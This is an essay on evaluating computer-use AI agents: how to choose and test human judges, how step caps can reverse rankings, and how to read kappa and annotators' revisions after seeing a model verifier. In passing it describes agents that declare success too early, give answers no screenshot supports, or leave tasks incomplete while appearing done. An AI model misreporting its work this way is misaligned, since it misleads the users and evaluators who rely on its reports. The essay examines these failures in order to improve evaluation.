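A judge could pass MMAC-Copilot's threshold with twenty hours in Tencent Meeting spent only joining meetings and listening, without ever having created a meeting or copied an invitation, which are two of the requests. Someone else could learn both in ten minutes. Total hours also don't show how recent the experience is, which matters if an update has since moved the buttons.

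Hours spent using an application also don't measure how carefully or consistently a person judges. When DeepMind's researchers reviewed failed human attempts in the Playhouse, they found that the annotators' part in the failures came from excessive strictness, ambiguous cases and simple mistakes. It isn't obvious that more time in the simulated house would have prevented any of these.

Several recent studies chose judges by occupation instead:

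- *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors in long tasks, used ten graduate students in AI.
- *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and software tools, used three people with substantial expertise in building such agents.
- *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of phone agents' safety, used two product-operations professionals who were familiar with mobile apps.

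An "expert" judge can be an experienced player or a researcher who has never used the application. The researcher may be quicker to suspect an agent that announces success too early, while the player is more likely to notice when an agent crafts the wrong item.

Judges can be consistent without a set number of hours of experience with the application. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, pairs of students gave the same verdict on 89.2% to 98.6% of runs, depending on the agent. They worked from written criteria for each task and had to cite the steps that supported each label, which probably helped. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because two people who don't know an application can overlook the same mistake.

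### Testing the judges

A more direct approach is to test both what judges know and how well they judge. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which AI agents attempted four open-ended tasks in Minecraft, such as making a waterfall and building a village house. The organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each judge watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done better.

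The contest's organisers asked judges for only 5 hours of experience with Minecraft, according to the instructions in *BEDD* (2023), a dataset from the same contest. They also provided example videos and explained what made them good. They checked judges' basic knowledge of the game with a questionnaire, asked them to justify their choices, and read the justifications to filter out poor answers.

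These judges got the large differences right. On all four tasks, they ranked two expert human players above every agent and put an agent that acted at random last. This is good evidence that a test doesn't always need judges with 16 hours of experience. It is weaker evidence about close calls, because nobody knew the correct order of the other agents. Choosing the better of two videos may also be easier than deciding whether one run succeeded.

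Practice recordings with known answers test judging directly. The outside annotators who labelled runs for Rosset and colleagues first worked through ten such recordings. Ten can teach the rules but are too few to separate good judges from mediocre ones. The table shows how often two hypothetical judges would pass a test with an 80% pass mark if their errors were independent.

| Judge's true accuracy | Chance of passing with 10 recordings | Chance of passing with 50 recordings |
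|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 99% |
| 70% | 38% | 8% |

Testers can also hide recordings with known answers among the ordinary ones, as DeepMind did with the reference episodes in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*. Judges can't make a special effort on recordings they don't recognise as tests, and the results show whether accuracy drops as people get tired or bored. But judges then spend part of their time on recordings that don't count toward the agents' scores.

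Both methods depend on the choice of recordings. Nearly everyone would pass a test made up of obvious successes and failures, so the set should include near misses, such as an agent that joins the wrong meeting. The answers also need to be right, because if the person who wrote them was too lenient, the test will select lenient judges.

For most purposes, a test like this is better than requiring a minimum number of hours of use. Hours still help in deciding whom to invite, because they are easy to ask about and someone who has never opened a complicated game will probably fail the test.

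### Comparing experts with non-experts

Direct comparisons of experienced and inexperienced judges on the same agent recordings are hard to find. *OSWorld-Pro* compared annotators' labels with those a reviewer made before seeing the annotators' labels, but it did so to estimate how much two independent people agree, not to measure the effect of expertise.

*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021), which studied whether agents move like people, has a useful design. Participants reported how familiar they were with the game and with similar games, then watched ten pairs of videos and chose the more human-like player in each. Six pairs showed a person and an agent, so those questions had a correct answer, and researchers could compare accuracy across levels of familiarity.

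*Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) used a similar test with more participants. They could distinguish two older agents from human players, but not a third agent whose training discouraged sudden turns and collisions with walls. The difficulty therefore depends on the agent as well as the judge, and enough knowledge to judge clumsy agents may be too little to judge better ones. Neither study had participants judge whether an agent had completed a task, which may require different knowledge.

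Fields that have used human raters for longer have better evidence. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators assess leading machine translation systems that crowd workers had already rated. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. But the professionals also marked individual errors instead of only giving overall scores, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

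The result probably also applies to tasks like the antimatter comparison, where someone without the right knowledge can't see the mistake. It is less relevant to judging whether a camera is on.

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers' ratings of stories with English teachers' ratings. The teachers' ratings distinguished human-written stories from a model's, but the crowd workers' ratings did not, even after strict screening of the workers. The workers did better when they saw a human-written text beside the model's. Judging the quality of a story is more subjective than judging whether an agent sent a message, but giving judges an example for comparison should also work well for agent recordings, because testers can easily show them a recording of a correct run.

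The most similar studies come from usability research, which examines how easily people can use software. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) had four evaluators analyse videos of the same four sessions. Of the 93 problems they found in total, only 20% were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were each found by only one evaluator. This variation between people who watch the same sessions is called the evaluator effect.

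The evaluator effect should be much smaller for a judge who only has to decide whether a song is playing. Usability evaluators have to find every problem without knowing in advance what to look for. A judge looking for side effects or irrelevant actions has much the same task, so the effect is a greater concern under the strict rule than under the outcome-only rule.

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, reports that novices' labels usually vary more than experts', but that feedback, good examples and practice make novices more consistent. It also notes that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely because they share the same biases.

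### When knowledge gets in the way

Experience with an application can lead a judge to assume something that the recording doesn't show. A regular Spotify user who knows which button saves a song may pass the run as soon as the agent clicks it, while a newcomer may wait for the confirmation and notice that it never appears. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators admitted to filling such gaps with background knowledge.

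This is a reason to change the judge's instructions rather than hire novices. Judges could mark when the decisive evidence appears, and fail the run or flag it as unclear if they can't find any. *MM-ToolSandBox* gave its experts a list of each run's changes to the stored data, which left them less to assume.

A different problem arises if judges helped to train the agent. Abi Raad and colleagues thank a single team of participants for producing gameplay data and evaluating the agents, but do not make clear whether the same people did both. SIMA learned by imitating human players. A judge who supplied some of that gameplay might see the agent's habits as the normal way to do a task and regard another agent's equally good route as irrelevant.

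Such a bias would have little effect on comparisons between versions of SIMA that learned from the same players, but it could matter more in a comparison with an outside agent, particularly under the strict rule. Experienced players are scarce, so it may be hard to avoid using the same people to contribute data and to judge. The testers could at least record who contributed data for each game and check whether those judges score the agent higher than others do.

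### How to test a threshold

A study of the 16-hour threshold would show the same recordings to judges with different amounts of experience. Ideally, it would recruit people who have never used the application and randomly assign them to, say, 0, 5, 16 or 40 hours of practice. Comparing existing novices and veterans would be less conclusive, because people who choose to play a game for 100 hours may differ from others in more than experience.

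The correct answers should come from the application's state, so that they don't depend on another judge's opinion. MobileGym's simulated phone would work for everyday apps, and so would desktop programs whose files a script can read. Someone would still have to review cases where many judges disagree with the automatic check, since these checks also make mistakes. This method would test only judgements of the outcome, because the final state doesn't show whether an earlier click was irrelevant.

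The recordings should include tasks that anyone can judge and tasks that require knowledge of the application, with plenty of attempts that narrowly fail. Researchers should report false positives and false negatives separately for each kind of task, since experience with the application might reduce one and increase the other.

The study would not have to be very large. If verdicts were independent, about 60 verdicts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 90% accuracy. Detecting a difference between 85% and 90% would take about 700 per group, which 14 judges could give by judging 50 recordings each. The real numbers would be somewhat different because some judges are better than others and some recordings are harder.

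The result would be more useful with another group of judges, who have no experience but watch a correct run of each task before they start. If these judges did as well as the 16-hour group, testers could replace two days of play with a few minutes of video. If they did worse only on tasks like the antimatter comparison, testers could use experienced players only for those tasks.

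## Where to stop a run

Judges can assess only what the agent did before its run ended, and some runs would never end without a step cap. MobileGym's untrained model kept pressing a disabled "Post" button until it ran out of steps. MMAC-Copilot could get stuck similarly, because its planner revises the plan whenever the checking model finds a fault, and the published algorithm does not limit the number of attempts.

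### What the cap counts

The simplest unit for a limit is the action, such as a click or typed text. Anyone can count actions from a log, and the count doesn't depend on how fast the computer is. A time limit in seconds suits video games, which keep running while the agent thinks, but it also penalises an agent for a slow server. Rounds are the hardest unit to interpret, because one round may contain several actions and several calls to AI models.

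Song and colleagues gave agents 30 "execution rounds" per task and did not define the term. The nearest thing in their algorithm is one pass through its loop, in which one model carries out a subtask and another checks the result. Their "Love Story" example gives quite different totals depending on the unit:

| Unit | Total if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Passes through the loop | 3 (open Spotify, search for the song, click play) |
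| Commands, clicks and text entries | At least 4 |
| Calls to AI models | At least 7 (one to plan, three to act, three to check) |

The difference grows when an attempt fails. Each new attempt at a subtask needs at least three model calls: one to revise the plan, one to act and one to check. On a task with a single subtask, a cap of 30 rounds would allow 30 attempts if a round is a pass through the loop, but at most ten if it is a model call.

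Later papers are often clearer, though their steps are not always comparable. Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, tested an agent that simulates how people use a desktop computer. They gave it and its competitors 30 steps per task but warned that a step can involve more than one model call. COGENT makes several calls before most actions, so it can do far more computing than a simpler agent under the same cap. To roughly match COGENT's number of calls, the team added a competitor that proposed five actions at every step and chose the most common one.

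In *OSWorld 2.0*, some agents could perform several actions in one step. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions in 103 steps when it could group actions, and about 190 steps of one action each when it could not. A cap on steps therefore restricts an agent much less when it can group actions.

*Surfer 2* (2025) describes an agent for websites, desktops and phones. On web tasks, a planning component may take up to 20 steps, and a second component may take up to 50 steps on each subtask it receives. If every planning step produced a subtask, a run could reach 1,000 steps. On OSWorld, the stated maximum is 100 steps, but when the agent reaches it, the system clears the agent's memory and lets it continue from the current screen.

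### Whether a cap makes judging less subjective

Song and colleagues wanted their cap to reduce subjectivity, and it does prevent the tester from waiting longer for a favoured agent. But the judge sees the recording only after the run has ended, so every decision except when to stop waiting is still up to the judge.

A vague cap can even make a run harder to judge. Suppose an agent completes its task by turning on the camera in round 29, but is still checking its work when round 30 ends. Under MMAC-Copilot's rule, a task fails if it is "not completed within 30 rounds", which leaves unclear whether the agent must also finish its checks by then. Under the outcome-only rule, the sensible verdict is success.

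The 30-round cap may have had little effect on the results, because most of the requests were short. Thirty model calls would be plenty for turning on a camera, for example. The cap could have mattered more for fishing in Genshin Impact, where a player has to wait for a bite. Song and colleagues do not report how many runs reached the cap.

### How a cap can reverse a ranking

Let T be the step at which a run first meets the condition for success. If the run would never succeed, T is infinite. For n runs, the score at cap c is:

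S(c) = (number of runs with T ≤ c) / n

Raising the cap can only raise this score or leave it unchanged, but it may raise one agent's score much more than another's. Suppose agent A succeeds in 60% of runs by step 15 and 62% by step 50, while agent B succeeds in 45% and 75%. If both scores rise steadily in between, the results are:

| Cap | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 60% | 45% | A |
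| 30 steps | 61% | 58% | A |
| 40 steps | 61% | 66% | B |
| 50 steps | 62% | 75% | B |

B overtakes A at about step 34, so A might suit someone who wants quick help with small jobs, and B might suit someone who can leave an agent to work. Readers of a paper that tests only one step cap can't see this choice, and developers who know how their agent behaves could pick the cap that favours it.

Papers should therefore publish the whole S(c) curve. This takes little extra work, because researchers can run each agent once under the highest cap, record T for each success, and use those values to calculate the score at every lower cap. Judges would only have to mark the moment of success, as DeepMind's annotators did for the Standardised Test Suite in 2022.

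An agent that knows its step budget may work differently with 15 steps than with 50, so researchers would have to test each cap separately. If success depends on the final state, as in MMAC-Copilot's formal definition, an agent that reaches the goal and then undoes it fails. The score at each cap should then depend on the state at that step, so a higher cap could lower the score.

Even when a paper reports only one cap, the share of unfinished runs limits how much a higher cap could raise the score. If S(c) is the score at cap c and U(c) is the share of runs still going at that cap, the score at any higher cap is at most S(c) + U(c), provided that finished runs are not resumed.

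Rosset and colleagues used their Universal Verifier to measure the success rates of two agents on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks. Fara-7B scored 23.2% and left 17.0% of runs unfinished, while an agent built on GPT-5 scored 39.9% and left 7.7% unfinished. If every unfinished Fara-7B run had gone on to succeed, its score would have been 40.2%, practically level with the GPT-5 agent's existing score. On WebVoyager, Fara-7B could have reached at most 42.1%, against 71.0% for the GPT-5 agent, so a higher cap could not have changed the order.

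### How much extra steps help

OSWorld's original experiments allowed 15 steps. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agents' efficiency on the same tasks, lists published results with caps of 15, 50 and 100 steps. GPT-4 scored at most 11.7% with 15 steps, and Agent S2, using Gemini 2.5, scored 41.4% with 50. The newer agent is surely better, but part of the gap may come from its 35 extra steps.

Comparing one agent under two caps avoids this problem. *OS-Symphony* (2026), which presents another desktop agent, lists Agent S3 with GPT-5 at 54.1% under a 50-step cap and 56.6% under a 100-step cap. Doubling the cap added only 2.5 points, or about nine tasks, and some of that could be chance if the scores came from separate runs.

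The gain is small partly because agents often stop long before the cap. Most of OS-Symphony's runs, successful or not, ended within 15 steps, though it was allowed 100. It tended to stop early, with high confidence that the task was finished. A higher cap can't help an agent that has already stopped, which is why *Surfer 2* also set a minimum of 15 steps on OSWorld.

Longer tasks need much higher caps. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. The XLANG Lab tested agents with caps of 150, 300 and 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks under each cap, and averaged only 95 steps even when allowed 500.

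Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, completed 13.9% with the 500-step cap, so it was practically level with GPT-5.5. But Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps, so a cap of 150 would have cut off its average run less than halfway through and probably given GPT-5.5 a clear lead.

These results show roughly how many steps long-running agents needed in mid-2026. The six models that the lab tested with one action per step averaged between 174 and 327 steps. On tasks that would take a person more than two hours, average use was always above 150 steps, and it was between 301 and 450 in 43% of cases. Researchers would learn almost nothing about such tasks from runs capped at 30 or 50 steps. A cap of 500 is more reasonable, although some runs would still need more.

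It is less clear that a cap above 500 steps would have raised the scores much. In the lab's analysis of task length, no agent completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. The lab attributes the failures mainly to agents losing track of requirements and not checking their work. GPT-5.5's flat scores support this explanation for that model, but slower agents may still have run out of steps on the longest tasks.

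### What happens to runs that reach the cap

Rosset and colleagues re-analysed AgentRewardBench, a collection of web runs with expert labels, and found that 707 runs had exceeded their step budget. The experts had marked 94% of these as failures. Testers could apparently save a great deal of viewing by failing such runs automatically, and they would rarely contradict a human judge.

Agents tend to waste their extra steps. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes two common patterns: the agent loops or repeats equivalent actions without making progress, or it misunderstands the task early on and then takes sensible steps towards the wrong goal. Dong's annotations in OSWorld-Pro are consistent with this. Agents took an average of 6.2 steps on the intermediate goals they completed, but 18.7 on those where they made some progress and never finished.

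However, the 94% figure does not show that the budgets were high enough, because an agent that was two clicks from success when its run ended also counts as a failure. To find out how many such runs there were, researchers would have to let some runs continue past the budget.

The figure also leaves about 42 runs that people marked as successes. Such cases were much more common in Chi and colleagues' test, where reviewers examined the complete record of each run and could pass it even if the agent had used all 30 steps. The last column below shows what each agent would have scored if reaching step 30 had meant automatic failure.

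| Agent, on 43 Windows tasks | Runs that reached 30 steps | Successes among them | Success rate | Rate with automatic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGENT | 16 | 5 | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Ordinary computer-use agent | 16 | 4 | 46.5% | 37.2% |
| Same agent, told to act like a user | 20 | 5 | 44.2% | 32.6% |

Automatically failing these 52 runs would have been wrong for 14 of them, or 27%, and would have lowered the scores by 9 to 12 points. Some agents may have finished on the last step, and others may have reached the goal earlier and kept going. A judge should look at runs that reach the cap, or at least at a random sample of them, before they are counted as failures. If a test also requires agents to stop by themselves, it should report late stopping separately.

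### Time limits that people cannot meet

*SIMA 2* reports human scores both with and without the agents' time limits, some of which were only three seconds. The SIMA Team attributes the players' trouble with these limits mainly to inattention at the start, equipment delays, and the difficulty of operating the controls quickly enough. These causes have little to do with whether a player understands the instruction.

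A time limit like this can lower the human score, which makes an agent look closer to human ability than it is. People did substantially better on combat tasks without a limit. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly. If the deer runs, the player has to chase it and may run out of time.

More time would probably help people more than agents. In two games that were new to both, the SIMA Team found that people were more likely to fail because they ran out of time, while agents tended to fail because they explored badly. An agent searching in the wrong place may gain little from another minute.

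Researchers can use the timed human score to compare people and agents under the same conditions. The untimed human score is closer to what people are able to do, and the SIMA Team treats it as an approximate upper bound. If people fail a task under the time limit but complete it without one, the task is a test of speed, and researchers should either label it as one or extend the limit. They could also start the clock after the player has had time to read the instruction.

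### Fixed caps and caps that depend on the task

A single cap on actions for all tasks is easy to explain and apply, but it is stricter on long tasks than on short ones. Thirty actions are generous for opening a friends list but may be too few for filling in a long form. If most long tasks are impossible within the limit, the score mainly reflects performance on short ones.

Wu and colleagues avoided this in MobileGym by giving each task a budget of 15, 30, 45 or 60 steps. They checked by hand that each budget comfortably exceeded the shortest way of doing the task, and added 15 steps when the agent had to enter its answer in a form. *Surfer 2* set a single limit of 150 steps for every task in AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, because one of them takes about 60 steps even by the shortest route.

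Testers could make the link to task length explicit. If a person needs h steps for a task, the cap could be:

c = a + k × h

Here k is the number of steps the agent may take for each step a person needs, and a is a fixed allowance of extra steps for looking around. With a = 10 and k = 2, a two-step task gets 14 steps and a 30-step task gets 70. The allowance matters for short tasks. Without it, the agent would have only four steps for the two-step task and could fail after opening one wrong menu.

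Choosing h is difficult. In Chi and colleagues' data, people working without a cap averaged about 30 actions on the 43 tasks, so the agents' limit of 30 steps was close to that average and well below what some people used. The average also depends on how actions are counted, because the researchers merged consecutive keystrokes into one text entry and left out the agents' waiting steps.

People and agents may also do the same task in quite different ways. On the tasks that each agent completed, the three agents in the table above averaged 10 to 16 actions, while people averaged 21 to 23. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its steps on code, files and direct commands to applications, and one such command can replace many clicks. A human step count is a reasonable guide to how long a task is, but not to how many steps a particular agent should need.

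*OSWorld-Human* uses human step counts to adjust the score, rather than the step cap, giving less credit for successes that took more steps than a person needed. This changes some rankings. Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 beat UI-TARS-72B-DPO by 34.5% to 23.7% on ordinary success, with both capped at 50 steps. After the adjustment, Agent S2 lost by 6.6% to 11.0%. An agent that rarely succeeds can get a similar adjusted score to one that often succeeds slowly, but a curve of success against steps shows the difference.

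For short tasks of similar length, a fixed cap is good enough if few runs reach it. For a mixed set, caps that depend on the task are fairer. It is better to set them too high than too low, because researchers can calculate the score at a lower cap later but cannot find out what an agent would have done after they stopped it.

### Longer runs mean longer recordings

The main argument against a high step cap is that someone may have to watch the longer recordings. Each extra step adds a screen to every run still going, but raises the score only if a run succeeds at that step. If Chi and colleagues had raised their cap from 30 to 50, COGENT's 16 unfinished or late runs could have produced up to 320 more steps to review, but at most 11 of those runs could have become new successes.

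The recordings in Dong's OSWorld-Pro range from 5 to 149 steps and average 55, and a judge can review them as a series of screenshots. A run of 500 steps is much harder to watch. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* paused for three seconds after each action, so 500 single actions would take at least 25 minutes, not counting the model's thinking time. That viewing time costs money, and a tired judge may miss the few seconds that decide the verdict.

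Testers can cut the pauses out of a recording and let judges skip backwards and forwards, as DeepMind's annotators could. A program can also flag long stretches in which the screen doesn't change or the agent repeats the same action. Judges should still be able to watch those stretches, because repeated clicks on "Send" may be a harmless loop or may have sent ten copies of the same message.

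## How often judges agree and what they miss

A judge who misses the decisive seconds of a recording doesn't know it, and neither does the researcher who collects the verdict. The easiest way to find such mistakes is to have a second judge watch the same recording. If both judges follow the same rule but disagree on whether the run passed, at least one of them is probably wrong.

### Agreement beyond chance

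The simplest measure is the share of recordings on which two judges give the same verdict. This share can be high even if the judges are careless. If an agent fails 95 runs out of 100, two people who fail every run without watching will agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements, and pₑ is the share expected if each judge gave the same number of successes and failures but assigned them at random.

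*Interactive Reward Agent* gives a small example, comparing human reviewers with a model judge on 100 runs. The same calculation works for two people.

| | Model judge: success | Model judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: success | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Human: failure | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The two agree on 23 + 71 = 94 runs, so pₒ is 0.94. By chance, both would say "success" in 0.29 × 0.23 = 6.7% of cases and "failure" in 0.71 × 0.77 = 54.7%, so pₑ is about 0.613. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or 0.84.

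Kappa can be undefined even when judges agree completely. In the same test, the human reviewers and the model judge marked every Chrome run as a failure. Chance agreement was therefore 1, which makes the kappa formula divide by zero, so *Interactive Reward Agent* lists the value as not applicable.

### Two annotators and a model's verdict

Browserbase's annotators labelled 106 web runs for Rosset and colleagues. Their labels also show how human verdicts change when people see a model's opinion. After ten practice runs, at least two annotators judged each run in two stages.

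In the first stage, the annotators saw the task, the run and the criteria that the Universal Verifier had written, but not its scores. They decided whether the agent had achieved the user's goal (the outcome) and whether it had worked well (the process), which they also scored. In the second stage, they saw the verifier's verdict, scores and reasoning, and said whether they agreed with it. Because both annotators worked from the same criteria, they may have agreed with each other more often in the first stage than judges with only a video would have.

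The annotators disagreed on the outcome of 22 runs, with a kappa of 0.57, and on the process in 29 runs. Kappa for the process was 0.45 when the annotators answered yes or no, and 0.36 when Rosset and colleagues converted the scores into verdicts by counting 0.8 or more as a success. The conversion explains some of the difference, because it treats scores of 0.75 and 0.85 as a disagreement but 0 and 0.75 as an agreement.

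After seeing the verifier's verdict, the annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. All but one of the 34 changes brought them into agreement with the verifier. They also changed 25 process judgements, 24 of them towards the verifier's.

The paper reports 22 initial disagreements about outcomes in one place and 21 in another, probably because the kappas cover only the 103 runs with exactly two annotators. The study has 215 annotator-run pairs, which fits 103 runs with two annotators and three runs with three. The extra disagreement would then be about a run with three annotators.

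### Why kappa fell when disagreements did

Outcome disagreements fell to 18 after the annotators saw the verifier's verdict, but kappa also fell, from 0.57 to 0.53. Rosset and colleagues call this a slight improvement and do not explain why kappa went down. Rearranging the formula shows what happened:

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

| On the 103 runs with two annotators | Before the verdict | After the verdict |
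|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 21 | 18 |
| Observed agreement (pₒ) | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Chance agreement (pₑ), from the formula | 53% | 63% |
| Share of success verdicts that this implies | About 39% | About 25% |

The last row assumes that both annotators passed runs about equally often. It fits the recorded changes, because 31 changes to failure and 3 to success would lower the share of successes by about 14 percentage points.

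Successes had become rarer, so two people judging at random would have agreed more often. Before the verdict, random judging would have produced about 49 disagreements, and the annotators had 21, or 43% of that number. Afterwards, random judging would have produced about 38, and the annotators had 18, or 47%. Kappa is one minus this percentage, so it fell even though the annotators disagreed less.

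The same effect is clearer in the process verdicts, where the annotators agreed on 75 of the 103 runs both before and after, but kappa fell from 0.45 to 0.40. None of these changes is large for such a small sample, since the 95% confidence interval for the first outcome kappa is roughly 0.41 to 0.73.

Medical researchers call a low kappa despite high agreement the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that it arises when one outcome is very common or when a rater strongly favours one answer. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an extreme case in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa is 0.18 if 52 of those agreements are "yes", but 0.77 if 27 are "yes" and 26 are "no".

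It would be a mistake to dismiss a low kappa as an artefact, though. Suppose two judges are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently:

| Agent's true success rate | How often the judges agree | Kappa | Share of a judge's "failure" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 5% |
| 80% | 90.5% | 0.73 | 17% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |

The judges are equally accurate in every row. But when the agent nearly always succeeds, half of the failures they report are actually successes. The low kappa is a good reason to doubt those verdicts, but it does not mean that these judges are worse than the judges in another study. Researchers should therefore publish all four counts, as in the first table above, so that readers can calculate the measures they need. This will matter more as agents improve and failures become rare.

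### What the annotators had missed

Rosset and colleagues quote at length one annotator's account of the mistakes that the verifier revealed. In a task about neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn, the agent found the right page and extracted the names of the maps, but never gave the user the list. The annotator had passed the run because the agent had clearly found the information.

Another task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator accepted the answer because the agent had set all the right filters and sorted the results by price, but a cheaper car than the one the agent chose was visible in the filtered list.

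In a third run, the agent listed the services available at several UPS parcel points. The annotator accepted the list because the services sounded like ones UPS normally offers, but none appeared in any screenshot. Something similar happened when a user wanted a weekly house cleaner. The agent selected "weekly" on one website, then recommended a cleaner from a different source, with no evidence that this cleaner offered weekly visits.

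In each case the annotator gave credit for work that looked competent. This is one person's account, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 31 changes involved each kind of mistake. Still, it suggests that judges could avoid such mistakes by checking the agent's final answer against the request before they consider how the agent got there.

DeepMind's 2022 review of its Playhouse annotators found that they were too strict, but it checked only attempts they had marked as failures, so it could not have found lenient verdicts. The Universal Verifier is strict, so it mainly reveals human verdicts that were too lenient.

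### Correction or deference

The annotators may have changed their verdicts because the verifier showed them real mistakes, or because they deferred to a machine that sounded confident. The published error rates imply that the verifier passed only about 15 of the 106 runs, so nearly every conflict was over a run that an annotator had passed. In either case the changes would have turned successes into failures, so their direction doesn't show why the annotators made them.

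The annotators did not always defer to the verifier. If they initially passed 39% of runs, they gave about 80 success verdicts on the 103 runs. At most about 30 of these could have been for runs the verifier also passed, so at least 50 conflicted with its verdict. The annotators withdrew 31, so they must have kept about 20 or more. Their stated reasons are also easy to check, for example by looking for a cheaper Porsche in the list.

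However, the study had no control group. Asking people whether they agree with a verdict may encourage them to say yes, and some might have changed their minds simply because they looked at the run again. A better test would include some deliberately wrong verdicts with plausible reasons, to see how often people accept them. A new expert who hadn't seen the earlier verdicts would also settle each changed judgement.

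The revised labels are probably closer to the truth, because the mistakes described are real and easy to overlook. But people revised the labels after reading the verifier's reasoning, so they are not an independent test of the verifier.

### Agreement in other studies

Other studies report closer agreement, usually on different questions. Lù and colleagues had a second expert label at most 100 of one agent's runs on the WebArena benchmark, and in 89.3% of cases the experts agreed on whether the run succeeded. They do not report kappa, but since the experts judged 42.3% of these runs successful, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.78.

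In *LocalLSTC*, Li, Paik and Sui (2026) studied why desktop agents fail. Two AI researchers independently labelled 185 OSWorld runs, in which five agents attempted the same 37 tasks, without knowing which agent had produced each run. They looked for five kinds of "control failures" that were still unresolved when the run ended, such as repeating an action that had already proved useless or stopping without evidence that the task was done.

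In *Hippo* (2026), two annotators examined 200 WebArena runs that had passed the benchmark's automatic check. They judged whether each success was genuine or lucky.

| Study | What two people judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues | Outcome of web runs, before seeing the model's verdict | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Lù and colleagues | Success of one agent's web runs | 89.3% | About 0.78 (estimate) |
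| Li and colleagues | Any control failure in a desktop run | 87.6% | 0.751 |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Full completion of desktop tasks, by three agents | 89.2% to 98.6% | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| *Hippo* | Whether an accepted success was lucky | 97.5% | 0.95 |

The judges in these studies had different information, so these figures can't be used to rank the studies by the quality of their judges. Lù and colleagues' experts could read the agent's reasoning. Li and colleagues gave their annotators evidence from the benchmark's automatic check and told them to treat a score of zero as a sign of failure unless the record clearly contradicted it. Judges who start from the same score will agree more often than judges who have only a recording.

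The annotators agreed less on four of the five control failures than on whether there was any failure. The exception was useless repetition (kappa 0.792), which the guidelines define narrowly. Of the five, agreement was lowest for misjudging the result of an action (0.615). One annotator found failed recoveries in 28.1% of runs and the other in 18.4%. The rare label "other" is another example of the kappa paradox, with 90.3% agreement but a kappa of only 0.472.

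The studies differ most on how well judges agree about an agent's process. Rosset and colleagues found low agreement among their annotators and concluded that process is inherently more subjective than outcome. But *OSWorld-Pro* reports kappas of 0.847 to 0.987 between its annotators and a reviewer who had not yet seen their labels. Its annotators answered narrow questions about each step, such as which intermediate goal it served and whether it made progress, while Rosset and colleagues' annotators had to judge the whole process at once.

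Process therefore seems hard to judge mainly when the question is broad. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because feedback from OSWorld-Pro's reviewers probably made the annotators' later labels more alike.

A judge can also be reliable on one kind of question and less so on another. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, four people each judged whole runs and the individual success criteria. The person who agreed least with a model judge on whole runs agreed with it most on the criteria.

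### The disputed successes in AgentRewardBench

Two judges can agree and both be wrong. This is the main concern about AgentRewardBench. One of Rosset and colleagues' experts reviewed a sample of 30 runs labeled successful in the benchmark and disputed eight of them.

The sample was 30 of the 312 successful runs in which the agent had stopped within its step budget. Rosset and colleagues call the result a false positive rate of about 0.27, but it is the share of passes that the expert considered wrong. A false positive rate is the share of failures that judges pass. Because the sample was small, the true share in such runs could plausibly be from 14% to 44%.

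Different rules may explain some of the eight cases. Lù and colleagues asked annotators about success and side effects separately, so an agent that bought the right product and several others could still count as successful. Under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, such a run fails, and so does one where the agent makes a false claim, even if most of its work is right.

Other cases look like oversights under any rule, such as the phone screenshot that the original annotators accepted as a desktop one. Rosset and colleagues don't say how many of the eight were oversights. The expert also knew that the original annotators had passed every run in the sample, so may have searched harder for faults.

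The 89.3% agreement and the eight disputed successes are therefore compatible. The agreement figure measures how consistently Lù and colleagues' team applied its own standard, while the disputed successes came from an outside review that tested both the standard and the team's attention to detail. A benchmark needs both checks, and the outside review works best when the reviewer sees a mixture of passes and failures without knowing which is which.

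### What a recording cannot show

Some mistakes never appear on the recording. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a heading in a document, and the agent types the new heading but doesn't save the file. The final screenshot shows the right heading, while the file still contains the old one. A careful judge may notice the mistake if the program puts a small mark beside the name of an unsaved file, but some programs don't show any sign of it.

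A judge could also fail a run that succeeded, because an agent can change a file with a typed command while the word processor still shows the old version. Li and colleagues warn about this in their instructions to the model that checks their agent's work, and their system can reopen the file so that the screen shows its current contents.

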